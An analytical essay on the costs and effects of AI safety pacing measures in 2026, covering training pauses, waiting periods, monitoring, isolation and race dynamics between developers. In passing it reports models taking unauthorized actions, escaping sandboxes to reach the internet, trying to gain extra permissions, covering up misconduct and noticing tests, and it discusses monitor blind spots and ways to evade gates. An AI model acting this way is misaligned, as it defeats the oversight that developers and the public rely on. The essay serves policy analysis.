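For Anthropic, the more visible burden was on staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks to give itself time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It also stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments still need a manual review or better monitoring first.

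Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and they could not return until their teams had met set security criteria. If all of them had stayed from April to the end of August, the work would have taken about 60 years of engineers' time. Most of that time would otherwise have gone to products, since product teams stopped developing new features. But Anthropic also gave security work to pretraining researchers, which takes time directly from developing the next model.

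Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Engineers can fix a badly configured test environment once, but the models' tendencies may return with each new model, so developers will probably have to keep testing for them and training them away.

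Much of the burden on the two companies in 2026 came from catching up by moving existing jobs into secure environments. A company has to do this only once, and the next developer could plan the move instead of stopping work. Monitoring, security tests and the inconvenience of working without the internet continue for as long as the research does. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, as the company's normal practice.

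However, a developer may have to catch up more than once. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments, then used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that engineers had isolated, and a stronger model may find more. Stopping for two weeks would take up about 2% of a company's time if it happened every two years, and about 8% if it happened every six months.

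### Long gates

No developer has published an account of blocking all internal use for weeks while tests finished. The time outside testers have had before a release is the best guide to how long such a block might last.

In recent years, outside testers have usually had one to three weeks to test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, lists seven days for METR's tests of GPT-4.5, two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and eight days for SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Many models had outside tests of unknown length, so the listed times may not be typical.

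These periods show how much time companies allowed, which may be less than the testers needed. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer than the time it had. A gate of three working days would have caused little delay, but it would have ended without Apollo's assessment. METR's work on GPT-5 was more complete. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, so a gate that waited for those results would have lasted 22 days.

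A 22-day gate on a model that is 20% better at research than the last one would set research back by a little under four days, and the EU code's 20 business days would set it back by nearly five. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the setback from those 20 business days would be two weeks. The company would also lose any other work staff might have done with the model, including finding its faults.

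At least one developer says it already tests in this order. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one company said it had completed external safety tests before broad internal use, another said it had completed them afterwards, and a third said that beforehand it had completed only the tests on cyberattack, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). The question was only about broad internal use, so a company could answer "before" even if hundreds of its researchers were already using the model.

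Ordinary software companies have used gates for much longer. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who build software about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes fail. Its 2019 report found that organisations that required a senior manager or outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that changes failed less often where approval was more formal. DORA recommends review by colleagues and automated tests instead.

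The finding is a correlation from a survey, and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards. It also concerns failures that engineers notice and can usually reverse. Nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights, and a model quietly sabotaging research might not cause any visible failure.

Two of the likely reasons for DORA's result do apply here. People far from the work are poorly placed to judge it, and delays encourage teams to save up changes and make them all at once, which is riskier. Both are objections to having a distant committee approve every snapshot, but they apply much less to Anthropic's 24-hour check, in which specialists ran the tests themselves and research leaders reviewed one recommendation. According to The Next Web, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner told reporters that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet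 a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. That would avoid pointless waiting, but the company couldn't know in advance how long the delay would be.

### Whether cheap checks catch anything

The 24-hour check cost very little and missed the worst behaviour, which suggests that the cheapest safeguards are not always good ones. But a longer version of the same check might have missed it too.

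Clear cases of Mythos Preview covering up its own misconduct appeared in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, according to Anthropic. The company's whole alignment assessment generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, testers who ran 300,000 ordinary sessions would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing a cover-up. They would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance. Testers can improve their odds by putting the model in situations where a cover-up is more likely, but they have to guess which situations those are.

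Tests are also weaker when a model suspects it is being tested, and more time doesn't fix this. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also treats awareness of being tested as a problem for fixed tests, and describes limits to monitoring and auditing.

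Monitoring did better at Anthropic because it covered real work. It cost little per session and found behaviour that a dozen specialist assessments had missed, so a cheap safeguard can catch a lot if it covers the right activity. OpenAI's earlier monitoring was cheaper than its August system partly because it covered fewer places.

Little is known about how much monitors miss. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, found published information from only Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. If the monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters kept 80% of those, people would see only 72%. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees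 notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish what fraction of their models' output they monitor and what fraction of simulated attacks reach a human reviewer.

Until they do, a lack of serious alerts is hard to interpret. OpenAI's five months without a top-severity alert could mean that no model was scheming, or that the monitor couldn't recognise scheming.

Monitoring also works only after the model has acted. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide, so a model could continue for about an hour before Control Room stopped it. A gate prevents that hour of activity, and isolation limits what the model can do during it. A company that relies mainly on monitoring therefore also needs good isolation, and bears the cost of both.

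The research delays in this table assume a new model that makes research 20% faster than the previous one.

| Safeguard | What the developer pays | How often | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage, perhaps a few thousand dollars a month | Continuous | A record for investigators, if somebody reads it |
| Access and permission limits | A little staff time; some tasks the model can't finish | Continuous | Blocked at least one attempt by Mythos Preview to gain extra permissions |
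| 24-hour gate | About 4 hours of research; perhaps 36 working days of testing | Once per model | Some reassurance about theft of weights; missed the worst behaviour |
| Continuous monitoring | About 20% of the computing monitored, or 6% of the total if it covers 30% | Continuous | Found Mythos Preview's most serious incidents at Anthropic; rate of misses unknown |
| Isolation | Weeks of stalled work if built in a hurry; continued security testing | Mostly once, with upgrades for stronger models | Limits the damage when a model misbehaves |
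| Emergency pause | Two weeks of some training at OpenAI; several weeks at Anthropic | After an incident or a jump in dangerous capability | Time to build monitoring and isolation |
| Gate of 20 business days | Nearly 5 days of research; testers' time; all other uses of the model | Once per model, or per snapshot under a strict rule | Time for slow outside tests, which may still miss rare behaviour |

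## How far waiting periods delay later models

A waiting period on a single new model sets its developer back by at most the length of that period. If every new model has a waiting period, the developer can fall behind by more than the length of one period, because each model helps to build the next and the developer is always working with older tools than it might have had.

Suppose each new model takes research that staff would need 180 days to do without AI. Model 1 lets them work 1.5 times as fast as they could without AI, Model 2 twice as fast, Model 3 three times and Model 4 six times. They start building Model 2 on day 0, using Model 1. If they can use every model as soon as it is ready, Model 2 takes 120 days, Model 3 takes 90, Model 4 takes 60 and Model 5 takes 30, so they finish Model 5 on day 300.

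Now suppose they have to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Model 2 is still ready on day 120, but they spend the next 60 days building Model 3 with Model 1, which gets them halfway. They do the other half with Model 2 and finish on day 225, 15 days late. They finish Model 4 on day 305, 35 days late. Building Model 5 with Model 3 takes 60 days, as long as the wait, so they finish it on day 365, the first day they could have used Model 4.

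| Waiting period | Model 3 ready | Model 4 ready | Model 5 ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 210 | Day 270 | Day 300 |
| 60 days, for Model 2 only | Day 225 | Day 285 | Day 315 |
| 14 days, for every model | Day 213.5 | Day 278 | Day 315 |
| 60 days, for every model | Day 225 | Day 305 | Day 365 |
| 9 months (270 days), for every model | Day 240 | Day 360 | Day 457.5 |

A single 60-day wait delays every later model by 15 days. When the wait applies to every model, the company loses another 20 days on Model 4 and another 30 on Model 5, because each new model is a bigger improvement on the last. The total delay is 65 days, which is longer than the wait itself.

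The nine-month wait is 4.5 times as long as the 60-day wait but delays Model 5 only about 2.4 times as much, because a company that has already slowed down has fewer new models to miss out on.

If models improve smoothly instead of in jumps, and the wait is fairly short, the total comes to roughly:

total delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(AI's speed-up at the end ÷ AI's speed-up at the start)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, AI's speed-up rises from 1.5 to 6, a factor of 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. A 14-day wait would therefore delay later models by about 19 days if AI improves smoothly, compared with 15 days if it improves in three jumps. Because the formula contains no dates, the delay is about 19 days whether AI's speed-up quadruples in one year or in ten. A forecast of the delay therefore depends on how much AI will accelerate research, and very little on when.

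### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known estimates of these delays come from the AI Futures Project's simulation of a leading AI company, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. The simulation's main inputs are the company's computing power, its human staff, and its AI models' coding skill and research taste. Research taste is the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

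The simulation runs in a loop. People and AI models write the code for experiments, and the company's chips run them. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, which yields more ability from the same computing power, though good ideas become harder to find over time. More efficient software and more training produce a better model, which does more of the coding and eventually makes more of the research choices.

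Faster coding helps less and less unless the company also gets more chips. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures model treats labour and computing power as slight complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. In a simplified form with equal weights:

experiments = (½ × computing power^−0.15 + ½ × labour^−0.15)^(1/−0.15)

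Doubling the labour alone produces about 1.4 times as many experiments. A hundred times the labour produces about 6.8 times as many, and no amount of labour could produce more than about 100 times as many without more chips.

During a waiting period, the AI labour and AI research taste in the loop come from a model finished some time ago, while the company's chips and human staff are up to date.

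The simulation tracks several milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" can fully automate AI research. A "top-expert-dominating AI" matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans.

### The December 2026 forecasts

Lifland ran the model with a waiting period that begins in January 2027. With a 14-day wait kept up throughout, the median delay was about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the median delays were about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Results varied widely across the many simulations.

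Gould and Bostock used the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two", but they conclude that a wait of this length would not. At a little over two days of delay per day of waiting, an extra year would take a wait of at least six months, and probably longer because each added day of waiting adds less delay.

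The formula for smooth improvement shows roughly what these forecasts imply about AI research. If a 14-day wait causes a 14-day delay, AI's contribution to the pace of research must grow about 2.7-fold before AI can fully automate it. Starting from the 1.7× speed-up that the group estimated for November 2026, the speed-up would reach about 4.6×. If the same wait causes a 28-day delay, the contribution must grow about 7.4-fold, to nearly 13×. Someone who doubts that AI will ever make research go 13 times as fast has reason to expect a delay of less than 28 days.

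### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's simulation, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

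Amodei is describing how late one model will be, while Lifland is asking when AI will reach a certain level of ability. By then, the company will have trained several more models, using methods that its researchers kept improving during the six weeks. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November.

The missed training also becomes a smaller part of the total over time. In METR's simpler model, a company's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year for the next few years, and its software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in early 2026. At those rates, six weeks without training leave the company's accumulated training about 10% short. A year after the pause began, the missed training is less than 5% of a much larger total, and the company is about six or seven days behind. The delay would be shorter if AI had sped up the software work, or if the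 chips had run useful experiments during the pause.

Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. One likely reason is that the company's AI improves smoothly in the simulation, whereas a real company gets a new pretrained model all at once. If the next model makes research 20% faster and arrives six weeks late, staff lose about a week of work.

Pretraining may also matter more than it used to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a graph showing that pretraining had improved much faster over the past year or so, and proposed that developers agree on limits to it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would welcome such limits but prefer other methods. Pachocki acknowledges that the limits would not cover advances made outside pretraining, a weakness that Anthropic's delay shares.

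### Small updates, relabelled work and spare chips

The forecasts assume a wait for every small update, though Amodei's proposed law would apply only to large improvements. If half of the growth in AI's speed-up came from small updates that staff could use immediately, the total delay would roughly halve, from about two weeks to one under Anthropic's rule.

The simulation also assumes that staff obey the rule. Larsen and Dean would count any computing that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. They propose that companies log which model handles each internal request and which research jobs it starts. Auditors could then check whether a new model was helping to build its successor. They think further checks could keep the error in a company's reported computing to about 6%, even if the company was trying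 to mislead auditors.

That might be accurate enough for a cap on computing power, but a waiting period is easier to undermine with very little computing. A researcher could ask the new model for a research plan, label the request as safety testing, and have the old model carry out the plan. The request would barely show up in the company's accounts. If staff got a quarter of the new model's benefit this way, the delay would shrink by about a quarter. This could happen without anyone lying, since the plan might really have helped with the test.

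A company could also make up for using an older model by using more computing power. The AI Futures model divides a company's chips between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions, so it can't show managers moving chips to where they would help most during a wait. By Greenblatt's formula, 14% more computing power for experiments would make up for research labour that was 10% less effective. But the older model needs chips too, so a wait frees few of them unless staff use AI less. Managers would have to take most of the extra computing power from customers or from training.

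All three of these assumptions make the forecast delays too long, if anything.

### If computing power sets the pace

The delay would be shorter still if research depended mainly on chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which AI labour plays no part. It predicts a model's time horizon, which is METR's measure of how long a task (in human working time) the model can complete half the time. The time horizon depends on training computing power and on the quality of the company's algorithms, and the algorithms improve only through computing power spent on experiments. It follows that:

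growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research computing power

In this model, if a company's computing power grows half as fast, its AI models' time horizons also grow half as fast. Having to use an older AI model for research doesn't slow that growth, as long as the company's chips stay busy. A training delay can slow it by leaving chips idle, so this model would reverse Lifland's ranking of Anthropic's two measures.

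Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers trained the models with much the same methods but different amounts of computing power. Time horizons rose with computing power at about the same rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within them. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

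The test has a bigger limitation for waiting periods, because it shows what more computing power does when the algorithms stay the same, while a waiting period matters only if AI helps people find better algorithms. Past trends don't show whether AI does this either. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, and its forecasts stay the same if the number of researchers grows about as fast as computing power.

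METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, but Tadepalli attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI. The truth probably lies between the two models.

METR's simpler model is one version of that middle ground. It has 8 adjustable numbers where the AI Futures model has 33, and labour has between 12% and 35% of the combined weight of labour and computing power. As AI goes from automating half of AI research to automating 99% of it, the same human staff can do 50 times as much. This raises research output only about 1.5- to 4-fold, because chips remain scarce. Under the formula for smooth improvement, a 14-day wait applied throughout that period would delay later models by between 5 and 19 days. The delay is much the same as in the AI Futures model, even though METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032, five years later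 than the AI Futures Project now expects full automation.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The people making these forecasts want AI development to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. It's hard to say which way this would bias the results. A long forecast delay would make waiting periods look worthwhile, while a short one would support the group's argument that 14 days is too little. Gould and Bostock's agreement with Lifland adds little independent support, because all three used the same model.

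The model's record is a more serious problem. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2031. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. METR found that changing one number, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

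Changing the model's assumption about research taste also makes a large difference. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) presents a variant in which AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects real value, because that is hard to check. Top-expert-dominating AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is several times the delay from even a 90-day wait.

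Such errors affect the estimated delay less than the estimated date, because each simulation can be run with and without the wait, and a mistake about the date affects both runs. A mistake about how much AI speeds up research doesn't cancel out, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a reason to think the forecasters may be making one. At 80% reliability, time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI is that much worse at real research than at benchmarks, it may accelerate research less than the simulation predicts. The 1.7× estimate avoids some of this criticism because it is based on how fast Anthropic's models improved, though that improvement was also measured with benchmarks.

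If AI's speed-up at Anthropic rises from 1.7× to 3.4× during 2027, in three equal jumps, and the company's 14-day rule covers all three models, Anthropic should lose about nine days in total. An evaluator inside the company could test this by comparing teams' progress before and after each wait ends. A loss of only a day or two would suggest that chips or human judgement were limiting research, or that staff were getting round the rule.

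METR could also measure the overall pace again. Lifland's two-week figure implies that AI will be speeding up research four- or fivefold by the time it can fully automate that research. If the speed-up stays near 1.7× while models get much better, even a 90-day wait would delay later models by far less than two months.

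## Whether a developer that acts alone falls behind its rivals

A company that loses nine days a year to its own waiting period may not fall behind a rival, depending on how large its lead was and what it was competing for. It could fall behind in research, which would delay its later models. It could also release its current model late, earn less from it, or lose staff to competitors. These losses don't always occur together, and a safeguard that slows research may even help a company keep its staff.

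Delay is probably most expensive when it cuts into sales. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued in June that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period would last 120 days and competitors will catch up on a fixed date, releasing the model 14 days late uses up 12% of it, and releasing it 75 days late uses up more than 60%.

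But Ball was objecting to US government limits on who could use the newest models, and those limits directly reduce sales. A gate on internal use costs revenue only if it delays the release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a two-week gate could have fitted into that time. Under its 14-day rule, Anthropic may sell a model on the day training ends. The rule's main effect on revenue is that the next model arrives one to four days late, which costs roughly 1 to 3% of the revenue from that model's best 120 days. A gate that bars staff from all use could cost more, because staff would start finding faults later, which might delay the release.

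Acting alone could make it easier or harder for a developer to keep its researchers. Some may prefer a company that gives them its best model immediately, but others leave companies they think are careless. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four senior safety or ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI by August 2026, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its work. That is an outsider's opinion, and the article doesn't give reasons for the four departures.

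A company can also weaken its own capabilities research by moving staff to other work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Losing them could easily slow the next model more than a 14-day wait does, though a company can adopt the wait without moving anyone.

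### How large the leads are

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company that stopped all progress for 14 days while its rivals carried on would fall about half a point behind. A safeguard that lets research continue would set the company back much less.

| What the company does | Days lost | Points lost |
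|---|---|---|
| Waits 14 days on one new model, at 2026 speed-ups | 1 to 4 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Waits 14 days on each of three models, as AI's speed-up doubles | 9 | 0.35 |
| Waits 75 days on one model that is 20% better for research | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Stops everything for 14 days | 14 | 0.5 |
| Stops everything for 75 days | 75 | 2.9 |

In autumn 2026, leading models were mostly a few points apart on Epoch's scores. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results arrive, so they are best compared within a single list. In a later list, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 at 166, behind GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's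 Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place.

In November, Epoch's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on the index. A week is too short for four months of research, so OpenAI must already have had a comparable model nearly ready, which the public scores couldn't show.

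The models' ranking also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but it was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering, which probably matters more for AI research than mathematics does. That gap is about what a developer would lose by stopping all work for 75 days. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a different benchmark, covering fields such as chip design, finance and biology, despite doing badly at software engineering.

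When two companies are this close, losing a few days can decide which is first. But a new release can shift scores by several points and change the order anyway, while a 14-day wait sets a company back by a small fraction of one point. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company two months ahead lost nine days a year, its lead would last more than six years. The loss would grow if AI sped up research much more.

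However, a company that was alone in adopting a very long wait would probably lose its lead. In the earlier example of four successive models, a nine-month wait delayed the last one by more than five months.

### OpenAI and Anthropic after August 2026

In mid-August, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite public positions on pausing work. Anthropic said on a Friday that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI said it was pausing some work because it had found that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Both companies were preparing to sell shares for the first time.

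In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also cancelled a release. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancellation set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

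Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in early November and kept a twin model with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later. Three months after the pause, the two companies' best public models were about level.

This is weak evidence against the idea that any company that slows down alone will soon be unable to compete. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so it is a poor comparison. OpenAI had moved most of Astra's computing power to other models, which limited how much the pauses set it back. Nobody knows how far ahead OpenAI would have been in November without them, and some effects of the lost work may appear only in models released in 2027.

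By the end of November, Anthropic was the one delaying. On the day Amodei announced the six-week postponement of pretraining, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. If Anthropic's next model arrives about six weeks after comparable ones from its rivals, the delay will be a plausible reason. If it arrives first, the company had more room to delay than its rivals realised.

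### Pledges that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause or delay its models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing (quoted in Qi, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, 2026).

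The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is strongest when applied to a long pause, which could leave a company with outdated models, little revenue and no influence, and much weaker when applied to a safeguard that takes a few days. A company that falls a third of a point behind can still study dangerous models and advise governments. Anthropic itself adopted a waiting period nine months after dropping the old promise.

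The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which can fully replace its researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. Constantin notes that the company recently said it had reached its threshold for greatly speeding up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

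Neither situation resembles autumn 2026, when several companies were close together and AI agents had recently escaped from their developers' control. In a close race with a careless rival, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic may still choose to, as a revision in April made explicit. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

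Other companies have similar exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did.

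Clauses like these work better for release than for internal use. Outsiders can see when a rival releases a model and can test its protections, but they usually can't see whether the rival's staff started using an untested model the day training ended. A company looking for an excuse could assume the worst about its rivals, and one that wanted to match their safeguards might not know what they were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

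### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of this problem. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

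Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4. If the top teams are level, the winner takes no precautions, because any precaution would let the other team overtake it.

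In this model, extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about one another's capabilities. This complicates the case for having companies publish how much AI speeds up their research, because the same figures that help outsiders judge the risk could show a company exactly how much safety it would have to give up to keep up with its rivals.

The model fits a company that believes the next breakthrough will decide which company wins, perhaps because it expects a lead to keep growing. It fits the events of 2026 less well, because companies swapped places several times without anyone winning outright, and light safeguards set a company back by far less than the gap that a new release could open. A company may therefore be able to accept a waiting period even with a small lead.

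Qi models the timing of releases instead. Two companies work on models that get better and safer with time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market, 70% in the main example. Each company fears coming second, so both release too early. They release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units, whereas a company without competitors would wait until 2.40 and the best time for society would be 2.64.

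Qi then adds a compulsory delay between declaring a model finished and releasing it, during which the company may not improve the model. Qi concludes that companies will declare their models finished earlier but release them at the same time as before, so the models will be worse. With a delay of 0.19, they stop work at 0.19 instead of 0.38, and quality falls from about 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

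However, this conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's formulas. The delay reduces every payoff by the same proportion for both companies, so neither gains by declaring sooner. Both should still stop work at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with quality unchanged. Quality falls only if something fixes the release date, such as a rival that doesn't have to wait. A company that waited alone and still wanted to release at 0.38 would have to stop work at 0.19. Qi's mechanism is therefore a better argument against waiting alone than against a rule for everyone.

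Even then, this holds only if work on the model stops during the wait. Qi points out that if work can continue, a delay improves the model, and in this example quality would rise to about 0.43 by time 0.57. Anthropic's rule lets the company keep training during the 14 days. Qi also assumes that a better model is always safer, which fits internal use badly because a more capable model inside a company may be more dangerous. A company also doesn't win customers by being the first to let its own staff use a model, though it may gain a research advantage.

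Voluntary pledges do better in Qi's model. If each company can see whether the other has broken its promise, and breaking it brings a penalty, both can wait until 2.40. Companies normally can't see whether a rival has broken a promise about internal use, because that use is secret. Evaluators with employee-like access could help by reporting whether a company has kept its promise.

### The Race to the Top

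Amodei believes that a company can influence its rivals without an agreement, through what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it because job candidates, and sometimes customers or the media, reward it. Amodei stresses that the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. Amodei says that once a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

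If this worked for early safeguards, a company that adopted them first would attract staff, and its rivals would soon take on the same burden. It may have worked for embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, later advocated similar steps across the industry. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. Job candidates would find it harder to reward a waiting period, because they can't see from outside whether a company is keeping to it.

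In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages a race in capabilities as well as safety, since its rivals try to match it in both. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down about how much the practice matters.

Amodei says the method still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case against acting alone. If a company in second place can still influence the others, a company that falls slightly behind still has a reason to be careful. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and it was still among the leaders in November.

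### Rules for every developer

The obvious way to protect a careful company is to make its rivals take the same care. In September Amodei argued that companies could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they coordinated. The law Amodei proposed in November would apply the 60- to 90-day wait to every frontier developer.

Even if every company waits equally long, the one whose new model is the biggest improvement loses the most. In a 75-day wait, a company whose new model makes research 20% faster loses 12.5 days, while a rival whose model makes it only 5% faster loses about three and a half. If the first company was in the lead, its lead shrinks by about nine days.

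Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A freeze on new models would protect a leader's position. A waiting period on each new model protects it much less and may even weaken it, which partly answers the suspicion about who is asking for the rules.

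Companies most need a common rule when a safeguard takes a lot of resources. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that developers might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities research. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that had been devoting 64% to capabilities research would progress at only about a third of its former pace. A company that did this alone for long could not expect to stay near the front.

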